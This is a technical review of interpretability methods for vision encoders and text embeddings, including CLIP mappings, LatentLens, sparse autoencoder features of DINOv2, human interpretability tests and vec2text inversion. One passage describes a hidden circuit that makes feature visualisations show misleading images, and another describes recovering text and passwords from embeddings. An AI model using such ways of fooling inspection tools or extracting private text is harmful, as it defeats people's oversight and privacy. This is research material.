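The simplest choice is a single linear map, fitted to bring the encoder's final vector for an image close to CLIP's vector for the same image. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) still uses two such maps, one into CLIP's space and one back.

In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) also wanted to describe individual attention heads, as text-based decomposition does for CLIP. They first split the final vector $z$ into contributions, using an algorithm that works backwards from $z$ through the network's computation, separates every sum into its terms, and stops at nonlinear operations. For DINO and DINOv2, this gives 65 components from the later layers and one term for everything else, so $z = \sum_i c_i$. As in the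 CLIP work, these are direct contributions only.

The second step trains a linear map $f_i$ for each component by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_i \lVert f_i^\top f_i - I\rVert_F ,$$

where $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ is CLIP's vector for the same image, the average runs over ImageNet pictures without their labels, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

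The first term compares only the sum with CLIP's vector, and many sets of maps produce the same sum. Suppose two heads both output 1 for pictures of dogs and 0 otherwise, and CLIP's vector contains a 2 for dogs. The maps could multiply both outputs by 1, or the first by 2 and the second by 0. Both fit equally well, but in the second case only one head appears to respond to dogs. The second term discourages this by pushing each map towards a rotation. Rotations preserve lengths, so if a head's output varies more with shape than with texture, it will still do so after the mapping. TextSpan, the algorithm from the CLIP work, relies on this because it ranks descriptions by variance.

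To check the descriptions, Balasubramanian and colleagues used DeiT-B/16, an encoder trained to assign ImageNet labels. It has its own vector for each of the 1,000 classes, so TextSpan can list ten classes per component without using CLIP. They treated those lists as the reference and counted how many of their entries also appeared in the lists produced using CLIP.

| Mapping into CLIP's space | Share of exact matches | Cosine distance to CLIP's vectors |
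|---|---|---|
| One map for all components | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Separate maps, no rotation term | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| Separate maps with rotation term | 0.185 | 0.17 |

Two random lists of ten would match at a rate of about 0.01, so the maps do transfer information, but more than four in five entries differed even with the best method. One component's reference list included *library*, *medicine cabinet*, *bathtub*, *shoji screen* and *dining table*. The best mapping recovered the last three and returned the related *bookstore*, but it also returned *snorkel*, *red wolf* and *Norwich Terrier*. The rotation term improved the matches by a fifth while hardly changing the cosine distance, so a good overall fit is weak evidence that the description of any one component is right. DINO and DINOv2 have no class vectors of their own, so this match rate can't be computed for them.

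### LatentLens

Another way to interpret a vision encoder's vectors is through a language model. In a vision-language model, a small network called the *connector* turns the encoder's vector for each image patch into an activation that the language model can process alongside words. Researchers have tried to interpret these activations by comparing them with the language model's input embeddings (the vectors that represent words before the first layer) or with its output matrix, as the logit lens does, but the results often made no sense.

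In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue against comparing with these two matrices, because each holds one fixed vector per token. Their method compares with activations from text in context instead. For example, the activation for *clocks* in the phrase "stone tower with gold clocks" also reflects the tower and the gold.

It starts by running 2.99 million short descriptions of image regions, from the Visual Genome dataset, through the language model. At eight layers it stores the activations of the individual tokens, up to 20 for each vocabulary entry, together with the phrases they came from. To describe a patch with activation $h$, it computes the cosine similarity with every stored activation $r_j$,

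$$s_j = \frac{h^\top r_j}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert r_j\rVert},$$

and returns the five closest words with their phrases. The stored activation may come from a different layer than the patch. Nothing needs training beyond the vision-language model itself, and building the library takes about two hours of GPU computation per language model. A random one percent of the library works nearly as well as all of it.

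Krojer and colleagues applied this to 15 vision-language models. They built nine by combining three language models with three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). In each, they trained only the connector between the encoder and the language model, using detailed captions. The other six were existing models such as Molmo and Qwen2-VL.

OpenAI's GPT-5 acted as judge. It received the picture with the patch and its neighbours outlined in red, along with five words from one of the methods. A patch counted as interpretable if at least one word named something visible there, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the picture. To check the judge, Krojer and colleagues annotated 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with it in 84.4 percent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

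$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Observed agreement $p_o$ was 0.844 and kappa was 0.68, which implies chance agreement of about 0.51. This is substantial agreement, but the standard is lenient, since one vaguely related word in five is enough for a patch to be accepted. As a low baseline, the judge accepted about 12 percent of patches from a model whose connector had been trained for only 100 steps.

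The judge found an average of 68 percent of patches interpretable with LatentLens, 32 percent with the input embeddings and 24 percent with the logit lens, across the 15 models and all layers examined. Results varied widely between models. Molmo-7B-D reached 86 percent, while two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, reached 33 to 35 percent.

### A poor readout can hide content

The gap between methods is largest for DINOv2. When Krojer and colleagues connected it to Llama 3, the logit lens made 7.2 percent of patches interpretable, the tuned lens 6.4 percent, and LatentLens 77.4 percent. Someone with only the first two tools would have wrongly concluded that a person can read almost nothing in these activations.

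Part of the explanation is that patches entering the language model's first layer resembled word activations from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, more than those from the first. The connector apparently produces representations closer to those of words in context than to context-independent word embeddings. The logit lens also uses the output matrix, which scores what comes next rather than what the current patch shows. For a patch showing the printed word *couch*, LatentLens returned *couch* and the logit lens returned *potato*.

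A high interpretability score does not mean that the model uses the patches well. In Llama 3, DINOv2's patches were more often interpretable than SigLIP's, which scored 62.3 percent. Yet across the three language models, captions based on DINOv2 averaged 4.4 out of 10 for quality, against 6.8 for those based on CLIP and SigLIP. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the words LatentLens finds affect the text the model generates about the picture.

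### How the map can supply the meaning

The main objection to all these methods is that the map was trained using text or CLIP, so it may add meaning that the encoder lacks. However, the map's only input is the activation, so it cannot give different words to two patches with identical activations. If the descriptions reliably distinguish towers from lawns in new pictures, the encoder must distinguish them somehow. But the word *tower* comes from the map's training, and some of the apparent content may come from there too.

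An encoder might detect water but not birds, while nine in ten pictures of water in the map's training set contain ducks. A map that minimises squared error sends the water activation to the average CLIP vector of those pictures, which is dominated by ducks. The description will then be *duck* even for an empty lake. Testing on new pictures from the same source won't expose the mistake, because the description will be correct nine times out of ten.

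Krojer and colleagues tested how far the readings depend on the connector, but only for a CLIP encoder attached to the language model OLMo. Replacing the three-layer connector with a single linear map changed the share of interpretable patches by only 0.2 points, so the result doesn't depend on a connector flexible enough to construct complicated categories of its own. However, retraining the connector from a different random start replaced about half of each patch's five closest words, mostly with similar ones. When they trained it to say whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture instead of writing captions, the share fell by 34 points, and none of the original closest words remained. The words the judge still accepted were generic, such as *upper* and *background*. Caption training therefore brings the patches near the right words. But the captions may not have supplied the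 content, since a connector that only needs to output *top* or *bottom* doesn't need to pass on anything else.

Work on a related method for language models shows that a capable translator can be misleading. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines systems in which one language model answers questions about the activations of another. On a common set of factual questions, the best method averaged 64 percent with Llama 3, the same score Llama 3 achieved when given the original text and no activations.

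They then trained the first model on biographies of invented people with invented attributes. The second model answered none of the questions about these people correctly from the first model's activations. When they taught the facts only to the second model instead, it answered 12 to 50 percent of the questions correctly, depending on the method and the attribute, even though the activations could not have contained the answers. LatentLens retrieves stored words, so it cannot make up answers like this, but it shares the underlying problem of telling whether a description reflects the activations or the system used to interpret them.

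### Words and objects compared without a map

One way to avoid the objection is to do without the map. An image encoder accepts any picture, including a picture of a word. If it places a picture of the word *tiger* near photographs of tigers, the encoder already connects the two before anyone trains a map.

Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, ran this test on 14 models. They printed each word on 96 background photographs, and for each one made a control with the lettering scrambled into a textured patch. The *word direction* is the average difference between the encoder's outputs $f$ for the two versions, minus the mean over all words:

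$$d_w = \frac{1}{96}\sum_{k=1}^{96}\big[f(a_{k,w}) - f(b_{k,w})\big], \qquad \text{word direction of } w = d_w - \bar d$$

Here $a_{k,w}$ is background $k$ with the word $w$ printed on it, $b_{k,w}$ is the same picture with the lettering scrambled, and $\bar d$ is the mean of $d_w$ over all words. The *visual direction* of a class is the average output for about 50 photographs of that class, minus the mean over all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each of 200 class names, Gjølbye and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the word direction and the visual direction of that class. They also ranked all 1,000 classes by their similarity to each word.

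| Encoder | Mean similarity to named class | Named class among ten nearest |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B | 0.237 | 85.5% |
| DINOv3-H | 0.234 | 64.5% |
| DINOv3-7B | 0.120 | 32.5% |
| DINOv3-L | 0.025 | 12.0% |
| DINOv3-B | 0.002 | 1.0% |
| DINOv2-G | 0.001 | 0.5% |
| Web-DINO-1B | 0.001 | 2.0% |
| Untrained transformer | 0.005 | 0.5% |

Chance is zero in the first column of numbers and 1 percent in the second. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, also learned from images without captions, yet its H version matches CLIP-B on similarity. Text visible in the photographs does not explain this. DINOv3-H had a similarity of 0.230 with only photographs in which a detector found no text. Randomly reassigning the classes to the words reduced the similarity to about zero.

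How these models learned the connection is unresolved. DINOv3's training pictures came mainly from public Instagram posts, which often contain writing, so the model was exposed to words even though it was trained without captions. Size alone does not explain the connection, since DINOv2-G and Web-DINO-1B have a billion parameters or more and show no sign of it, and DINOv3-H does better than the larger 7B model it was distilled from.

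Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, reached a compatible result by another method. They trained classifiers on an encoder's activations for photographs and tested them on pictures of the written class names, and vice versa. Accuracy stayed near chance at every layer of the billion-parameter Web-DINO model and of MAE, an encoder trained to fill in missing patches. The classifiers did transfer in the deep layers of a 7-billion-parameter DINO model trained on four times as many images. To control for spelling, they also compared each photograph with its class name and with an unrelated word one letter away, such as *house* for a horse. In the billion-parameter DINO and MAE models, the two words stayed about equally close to the photograph.

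DINOv3-H already contains some of the correspondence between words and things, which partly answers the objection. But this correspondence appears almost entirely in the final layer, so it does not support descriptions of earlier layers. For DINOv2, the tests suggest that the connector has to supply the link to words that LatentLens detects. They do not show that DINOv2 fails to represent the objects, because an encoder may represent tigers well and still be unable to read printed words. Krojer and colleagues saw signs of this inability in pictures of printed text, where DINOv2's patches yielded generic words such as *screenshot* instead of the words on the page.

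Developers can also train the encoder to match text, but this may change the model they want to interpret. Gjølbye and colleagues fine-tuned ten image-only encoders to match captions, using pictures without visible writing. In DINOv3-H, the share of words with a synonym among their ten nearest neighbours rose from about 2 to 11 percent with four renderings per word, while its ability to match countries with capitals declined. The other nine encoders changed little. The researchers could not determine whether the training had brought out existing knowledge or added more, so a description of the tuned model may not apply to the original.

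### Separating the encoder from the map

Training the same connector on the outputs of an untrained encoder, with the same captions and judge, would provide a baseline for how many patches appear interpretable when the encoder has learned nothing. Giving the judge words retrieved for a different picture would separately measure its leniency.

A more demanding test would leave a concept out of the map's training. A researcher could remove every tiger from the training pictures and captions, then check whether patches showing tigers still map to *tiger*. The map could not have memorised that pairing, so success would mean that the encoder arranges animals much as the text space does. This test would be the counterpart of Li and colleagues' invented biographies. Pictures that break familiar associations, such as lakes without ducks, would reveal content that the map inferred from context.

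Restricting the map to a rotation also helps, because a rotation preserves all distances within each set of vectors and so cannot create groupings that the encoder lacks. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) uses a single rotation to align separately trained image and text encoders. The rotation can still attach the wrong names to images, so it needs testing on images not used to fit it. In the same paper, DINOv2 aligns with text models better than MAE does but less well than CLIP.

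The most direct check uses the map only to select components, then compares images in the encoder's own space. Balasubramanian and colleagues did this with a picture of a leopard-print handbag. Components selected for "pattern" retrieved pictures of leopards, and those selected for "fabric" retrieved other glossy bags, without using CLIP in the comparison. However, they adjusted the number of components for each picture by hand. They also removed ten components associated with location and tested the encoders on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on mismatched backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 80.0 to 91.1 percent for DINO and from 96.7 to 97.8 percent for DINOv2, which had little room to improve. In CLIP, removing random heads had produced part of a similar gain, so only the improvement beyond that of a random choice can be attributed to the labels.

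## DINOv2: a dictionary of visual features, and whether people can understand it

People can also interpret DINOv2 without translating its activations into text. They can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations and look at the photographs in which each feature is most active. Because the readout is a set of pictures, no connector or caption model can add meaning to it, but the viewer has to work out what a handful of pictures have in common and put that into words.

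### What the dictionary contains

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains an SAE with a dictionary of 32,000 features on DINOv2-B. For each picture, this encoder outputs 261 activations of 768 numbers: one for each of 256 patches, one for the class token, and four for *registers*, which are extra positions that belong to no patch. The SAE rebuilds each activation from about eight features and accounts for more than 88 percent of the variance. Ordinary SAEs tend to learn different features on each training run. To reduce this variation, Fel and colleagues required every feature to be a weighted average of real activations.

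They then asked which features matter for a given task. If a linear probe with weights $w_c$ computes the score for output $c$, the average contribution of feature $i$ is

$$\text{importance}_{i,c} = \mathbb{E}[z_i]\; d_i^\top w_c ,$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's activation and $d_i$ its direction. A feature with an average activation of 0.5, whose direction has a dot product of 4 with the weights for *rabbit*, adds 2 to the average rabbit score.

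Classification drew on a broad range of features. For many ImageNet classes, one of the three most important features was active almost everywhere except on the object. In a picture of a rabbit, such a feature is active on the surroundings but not on the rabbit. When the rabbit is masked out, the feature disappears from the surroundings too, so it is not a background detector. Fel and colleagues call these "elsewhere" features and read them as "the object exists, but not here". In a companion article, they suggest that spreading the evidence for a class across the picture helps DINOv2 when something hides part of the object.

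Segmentation, which assigns each part of a picture to an object, used a narrower set of features, and the 50 most important all followed the outlines of objects. For depth, Fel and colleagues altered pictures to remove one cue at a time, for example by blurring them locally to suppress shadows, and recorded which features reacted. They found three groups of features, which responded to converging perspective lines, to shadows and soft gradients of light, and to changes in fine detail, such as the blur behind a subject in focus. Some features reacted to several cues. Hundreds of others were active only on the registers and responded to properties of the whole picture, including motion blur, lighting and artistic style.

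### Directions or regions

SAEs are based on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which also requires the network's many directions to be nearly at right angles to each other, with only a few active at once. The DINOv2 dictionary fits this only in part. Three features, which encode whether a patch lies on the left, on the right or at the bottom, were active across the whole dataset. Many directions were also more closely aligned than random ones, especially among features that serve the same task. Some pairs, such as the features for white and black shirts, pointed in almost exactly opposite directions.

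This evidence comes from the dictionary, and the way an SAE learns could account for some of it. Fel and colleagues point out that an SAE that minimises squared error devotes more features to directions in which the activations vary a lot, so they also examined the activations directly. Within one picture, the patch activations formed a smooth, low-dimensional set, which stayed smooth after they removed positional information.

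Their alternative is the *Minkowski representation hypothesis*. It describes an activation as a sum of mixtures, each drawn from a different group of reference points called *archetypes*:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S}\;\sum_{j \in T_i} z_{ij}\,a_j, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j \in T_i} z_{ij} = 1$$

Here $T_i$ is a group of archetypes, such as animals or colours, $a_j$ is one archetype, and $S$ is the small set of groups in use. The possible mixtures of the archetypes in one group form a *convex* region, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Adding every point of one region to every point of another gives their Minkowski sum.

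An example with two numbers per activation shows how archetypes differ from directions. Suppose the animal archetypes are *rabbit* at (0, 0) and *cat* at (4, 0), and the colour archetypes are *brown* at (1, 1) and *white* at (1, 3). An animal that is three quarters rabbit and one quarter cat contributes (1, 0), and a colour halfway between brown and white contributes (1, 2), so the activation is (2, 2). All possible activations fill a rectangle with corners at (1, 1), (5, 1), (5, 3) and (1, 3). Moving left from (2, 2) makes the activation more rabbit-like until it reaches (1, 2), where the animal is entirely rabbit. Another step left gives (0, 2), which no mixture can produce. If concepts were directions, there would be no such limit. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why steering a model often stops working, or backfires, when the push is too strong.

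The way attention works gives the idea some support. As in CLIP, each head outputs a weighted average, which lies in a convex region, and the layer sums these outputs. This argument leaves out the MLPs' updates.

The measurements are harder to interpret. Fel and colleagues found that ten archetypes per picture reconstructed the picture's patches with less error than the SAE. But they chose the ten separately for each picture, while the SAE uses the same 32,000 features for all pictures, so the comparison favours the archetypes. They also found that a straight line between two patch activations soon leaves the region where real activations lie, while a path through neighbouring activations stays close to it. This is compatible with the hypothesis if different patches use different groups of archetypes, which the hypothesis allows. If all patches used the same groups, the region would be a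 sum of convex regions, which is itself convex and should contain the straight line. Fel and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and compatible with other geometries.

Even if the hypothesis is right, the activations of one layer don't determine the groups. In the example, the rectangle's horizontal side of length 4 could come from one animal group of that length or from two unrelated groups of lengths 1 and 3. Fel and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general, and conclude that researchers would need attention weights and earlier layers to resolve it.

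### Why forced-choice tests misled

A dictionary, whatever its geometry, is useful only to people who can understand its features. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people could understand the features of six vision transformers, but they first had to replace the usual test.

In that test, participants see pictures that strongly activate a unit and pictures that barely activate it. They then choose which of two new pictures activates it more. The test is flawed because people can answer by elimination. If the weakly activating pictures all show corn and one of the new pictures does too, participants can pick the other without knowing what the unit detects.

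Colin and colleagues measured the effect by replacing the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent for ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. In an earlier comparison by Zimmermann and colleagues, ResNet-50 had seemed more interpretable, with a score of 83 percent against 80 for ViT-B/32. The order reverses when the scores are measured from these baselines, because ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is more than 26 above its own.

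### Clicking and describing

For the new test, Colin and colleagues trained an SAE on the final activations of each model. They chose 559 ImageNet pictures and, for each one, took the three features that contributed most to the model's classification. Participants saw three hints about a feature: nine pictures that strongly activate it, a heatmap for each, and a synthetic image optimised to activate it. One group then clicked where they expected the feature in a new picture, with no second picture to rule out. The other group wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. After excluding people who failed attention checks or practice trials, Colin and colleagues analysed 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

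The click score compares the clicked pixel with the rest of the new picture's heatmap. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a value no higher than that of the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the same share for the heatmap's mean value. Then

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $p_\mu = 0.6$, a click at $p = 0.9$ scores 0.875 and one at $p = 0.3$ scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but strictly it is the score for a pixel of average value. Random clicks would score lower on average when a feature is confined to a small area. With $p_\mu = 0.8$, for example, they would average 0.35.

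They scored the descriptions in two ways. *Plausibility* is the CLIP similarity between a description and crops of the nine pictures, and unrelated pairs score about 0.19. *Agreement* is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table gives medians, with localizability (the click score) multiplied by 100.

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
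|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, supervised | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The two supervised models learned from labelled pictures. ViT-B, which is about the same size as the last four models, beat all of them on the three measures of understanding. DINOv2 came last for both localizability and agreement, yet people were most confident about its features. Its pictures apparently suggest an obvious interpretation that is often wrong, or at least different from the next person's. A researcher who labels DINOv2 features alone would have no warning of this.

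The size of the gap depends partly on how the heatmaps are made. Colin and colleagues used RISE, a method that covers random parts of a picture and records how the feature's activation changes. When they rescored the same clicks with a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. Its lead over DINOv2 fell from 15 points to 8.9, which is still substantial.

### What predicts an understandable feature

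Among the six models tested, the better ones did not have more understandable features. The rank correlation between localizability and accuracy was −0.48 for ImageNet classification and −0.54 for segmentation, and neither was statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent. Six models are too few to establish that, since a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. Even the correlation of −0.77 between segmentation and plausibility fell short, so the study could have missed a real trade-off.

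The best predictor was *locality*, the degree to which a feature's heatmap concentrates on a small area. It had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. The first correlation may partly reflect the scoring method, because the same heatmaps determine both locality and the click score. Agreement only compares texts with each other, so scoring alone doesn't explain the link. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on localizability.

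The other predictor was agreement with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On one dataset of human judgements, this agreement correlated with all three measures at 0.84 to 0.85, but on a second the correlations were weaker and not significant. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as those between species of butterfly, did not predict any of the three measures.

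### Example pictures and heatmaps as evidence

The pictures that activate a feature most strongly often share several properties, and the pictures alone don't show which one the feature encodes. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) describe a feature whose top pictures show birds with pale tail feathers, many of them in flight. The feature could encode the colour, the pose or flight. To find out, they scaled the feature up and down in the activations of the relevant patches and used a trained decoder to turn the modified activations back into pictures. Increasing the feature made the tail whiter.

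They then tested how much each kind of evidence helps. GPT-5.6 received an explanation of a feature and predicted which of two similar pictures would activate it more. For DINOv3 on a dataset of North American birds, GPT-5.6 was right 62.8 percent of the time with a text description and 66.3 percent with strongly activating pictures. Adding weakly activating pictures raised its accuracy to 73.0 percent, and adding the reconstructions raised it to 74.8 percent. The reconstructions helped in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset.

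This is again a choice between two pictures, so some of the gain from weakly activating pictures may come from ruling out the wrong one. Colin and colleagues' control, which replaces the strongly activating pictures with uninformative ones, would show how much. The reconstructions also have a weakness, since Gu and colleagues found that, for individual patch features, their edits moved the chosen feature in the intended direction in only 64.4 percent of cases.

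A different problem with heatmaps is that they can show either the patches where a feature is active (an activation map) or the parts of the picture that cause it to be active (an attribution map). The two maps can differ completely because attention mixes information across patches. For an "elsewhere" feature, the activation map covers the grass and the attribution map covers the rabbit.

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found the same mismatch in CLIP. One feature, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor, but spilled pills and a frowning face together caused it to activate. They inspected 100 features per layer by hand and found that such mismatches were rare before layer 9 but affected about 14 percent of features at layer 22. As a check, they started from a blank image and restored patches one by one.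 The feature returned much faster when they began with the patches with the highest attribution than when they began with those where it was most active.

Colin and colleagues' heatmaps are attribution maps, so their click test measures whether people can find what causes a feature to activate. That is the more useful question, but the test doesn't check whether people know where the feature is active. For an "elsewhere" feature, a participant could conclude "rabbit", click on the rabbit and score well without learning that the feature is inactive on the rabbit and active on everything around it.

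The third hint, the synthetic image, is the least reliable. *Feature visualisation* produces it by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until the unit responds as strongly as possible. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that the result can be unrelated to the unit's response to photographs. They gave an image classifier a small circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or a visualisation in progress. One unit then responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation showed a doughnut. With a variant of the circuit, they could make a visualisation show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

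Few developers would sabotage their own model this way, but Geirhos and colleagues found a related problem in ordinary networks, where visualisations pass through largely different units than natural pictures of the same class do. They also proved that the method is guaranteed reliable only for a very small set of functions. Colin and colleagues used a newer visualisation method and always showed it with the other two hints, so we can't tell from their scores whether it helped or misled people.

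### How far to trust the dictionary

All these tests take SAE features as the units to understand, and there is good evidence that such features often match real categories. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on DINOv3's activations without labels and looked for a single feature to match each of the 150 object classes in a segmentation dataset. Their best SAE had a reasonably good match for 45 percent of the classes, compared with 7.9 percent for principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data. The same procedure found features for the heads, eyes and dorsal fins of fish.

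In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) looked for features in DINOv2 that covered a whole category in a hierarchy of concepts, such as whales or woodwind instruments. They found 479 among 491,520 features, about one in a thousand, compared with 6 among the same number of random directions. In both studies, the researchers used existing labels to pick out the matching features, so a good match confirms that the dictionary contains a feature for *dorsal fin*, but not that a person browsing the dictionary would recognise it.

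Standard measures of SAE quality are not enough to judge how understandable the features are. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained 27 SAEs on three encoders, including DINOv2. A language model described each feature from captions of the pictures that activated it most, then used that description to predict the feature's activations on other pictures. The SAEs all explained 89 to 99 percent of the variance in the encoders' activations. But the correlation between predicted and real feature activations averaged only 0.02 to 0.43, depending on the SAE, and was not strongly related to any of the usual quality measures. Some of these SAEs were poor examples of the method, since in one type about half of all features were active at once. The captions also leave out visual detail. In a survey of 16 people, the automatic scores had a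 correlation of 0.62 with the human scores, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

A dictionary also depends on the random start of its training. When Colin and colleagues retrained each SAE from a different start, they found matches for 84 percent of DINOv2's features but only about half of CLIP's and DINOv3's. Counting only the stable features changed no model's localizability by more than 3.3 points, so DINOv2's low score is not due to an unusual random start. For language models, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with partly frozen, random components come within 3 to 8 percent of fully trained ones when a probe may use five features. A similar baseline in the click test would indicate how much meaning people can read into features that training did not shape.

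The most basic doubt is whether each feature corresponds to one concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) considers concepts that vary continuously, such as hue. An SAE can represent such a concept with a compact group of features that together span it, or with many features that each cover a small stretch. In the first case, no feature makes sense without the others. In the second, each feature shows only a fragment of the concept, such as a narrow range of greenish blues. Testing one feature at a time would then underrate the encoder, and DINOv2's low scores might partly reflect how the SAE divided the encoder's activations. Showing participants groups of related features would help to separate the SAE's effect from that of DINOv2 itself.

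## Text embedding models: recovering the text and splitting the vector

A text embedding model turns ordinary sentences into a single vector of several hundred to a few thousand numbers, which is harder to interpret than a language model's output. Search engines use this vector only to compute its similarity to other vectors, usually as a cosine.

The individual numbers in an embedding vector have no fixed meaning, because rotating all of a model's vectors in the same way would change the numbers but leave every cosine and search result the same. To understand a vector, a person can try to recover the text behind it, or split it into meaningful directions and see how these add up to a similarity score.

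### Guessing the text and correcting the guess

*Embedding inversion* means recovering a text from its embedding. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, treat it as a search for the text whose embedding is most similar to a given vector $e$:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \cos\big(\phi(x),\, e\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the embedding model. Trying every text is impossible. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about $10^{143}$ texts of 32 tokens.

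Their method, *vec2text*, instead trains two language models on pairs of texts and embeddings. One writes a first guess from $e$ alone. The other receives $e$, the current guess, the guess's embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and writes a better guess. The difference shows the direction of the guess's error. Vec2text then embeds the new guess and repeats the correction. The method has to run the embedding model on new texts but doesn't need its weights.

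Morris and colleagues tested vec2text on 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an open embedding model. The first guess never matched the original text exactly. After 50 rounds of correction, vec2text recovered 40.6 percent of the texts exactly, and keeping several candidate texts in each round raised this to 92 percent. The conditions were favourable because the inversion models had trained on passages of the same kind and length. For an OpenAI embedding model, the best rate of exact recovery was 60.9 percent for texts of about 32 tokens and 8 percent for texts of about 81.

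Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the strongest setting with the published inversion models and recovered 94 percent of the texts exactly. They also found that the method is sensitive to length. A version trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8 percent of 32-token texts, even though shorter texts contain less to recover.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text for two newer commercial models and retrained it for GTR-base. They used 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long, and allowed at most five rounds of correction with one candidate per round. The table gives the percentage of texts that vec2text recovered exactly, ignoring capitalisation and surrounding spaces.

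| Kind of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The 92 percent rate from 2023 also came from GTR-base, but the two studies used different texts, trained their inversion models differently and made different numbers of attempts, so their rates are not directly comparable. A low rate doesn't make a vector safe to publish, because a better attack might recover more. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes newer methods, including one that needs no training, but all of them require either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings.

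### What a recovered text does and does not explain

Some of a recovered text comes from the language model that writes it. Many health questions begin with "What are the symptoms of", and a language model can produce such phrases with little help from the vector. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack with shuffled embeddings or with no embeddings, so their results don't show how much the vector contributed. Image generators raise the same problem when they add plausible details to a picture. When Morris and colleagues inverted embeddings of clinical notes containing invented names, "Rhona Arntson" came back as "Rhona Arpson".

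Recovering passwords is better evidence that the vector itself contains details, because passwords are hard to guess from grammar and context. In tests by Seputis and colleagues on an OpenAI model, vec2text recovered 36 percent of easy passwords, such as "mafia4", and 4 percent of hard ones.

Vec2text can check a guess by embedding it, but the check is coarse. For the 81-token texts, the embeddings of the recovered and original texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, even though only 8 percent of the recovered texts matched the originals exactly. When two wordings have almost the same embedding, the choice between them depends largely on the language model.

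Even perfect inversion would not explain why a search query matched a document. Someone looking for that explanation usually has both texts already, and recovering them from their vectors would not show which parts made the similarity high.

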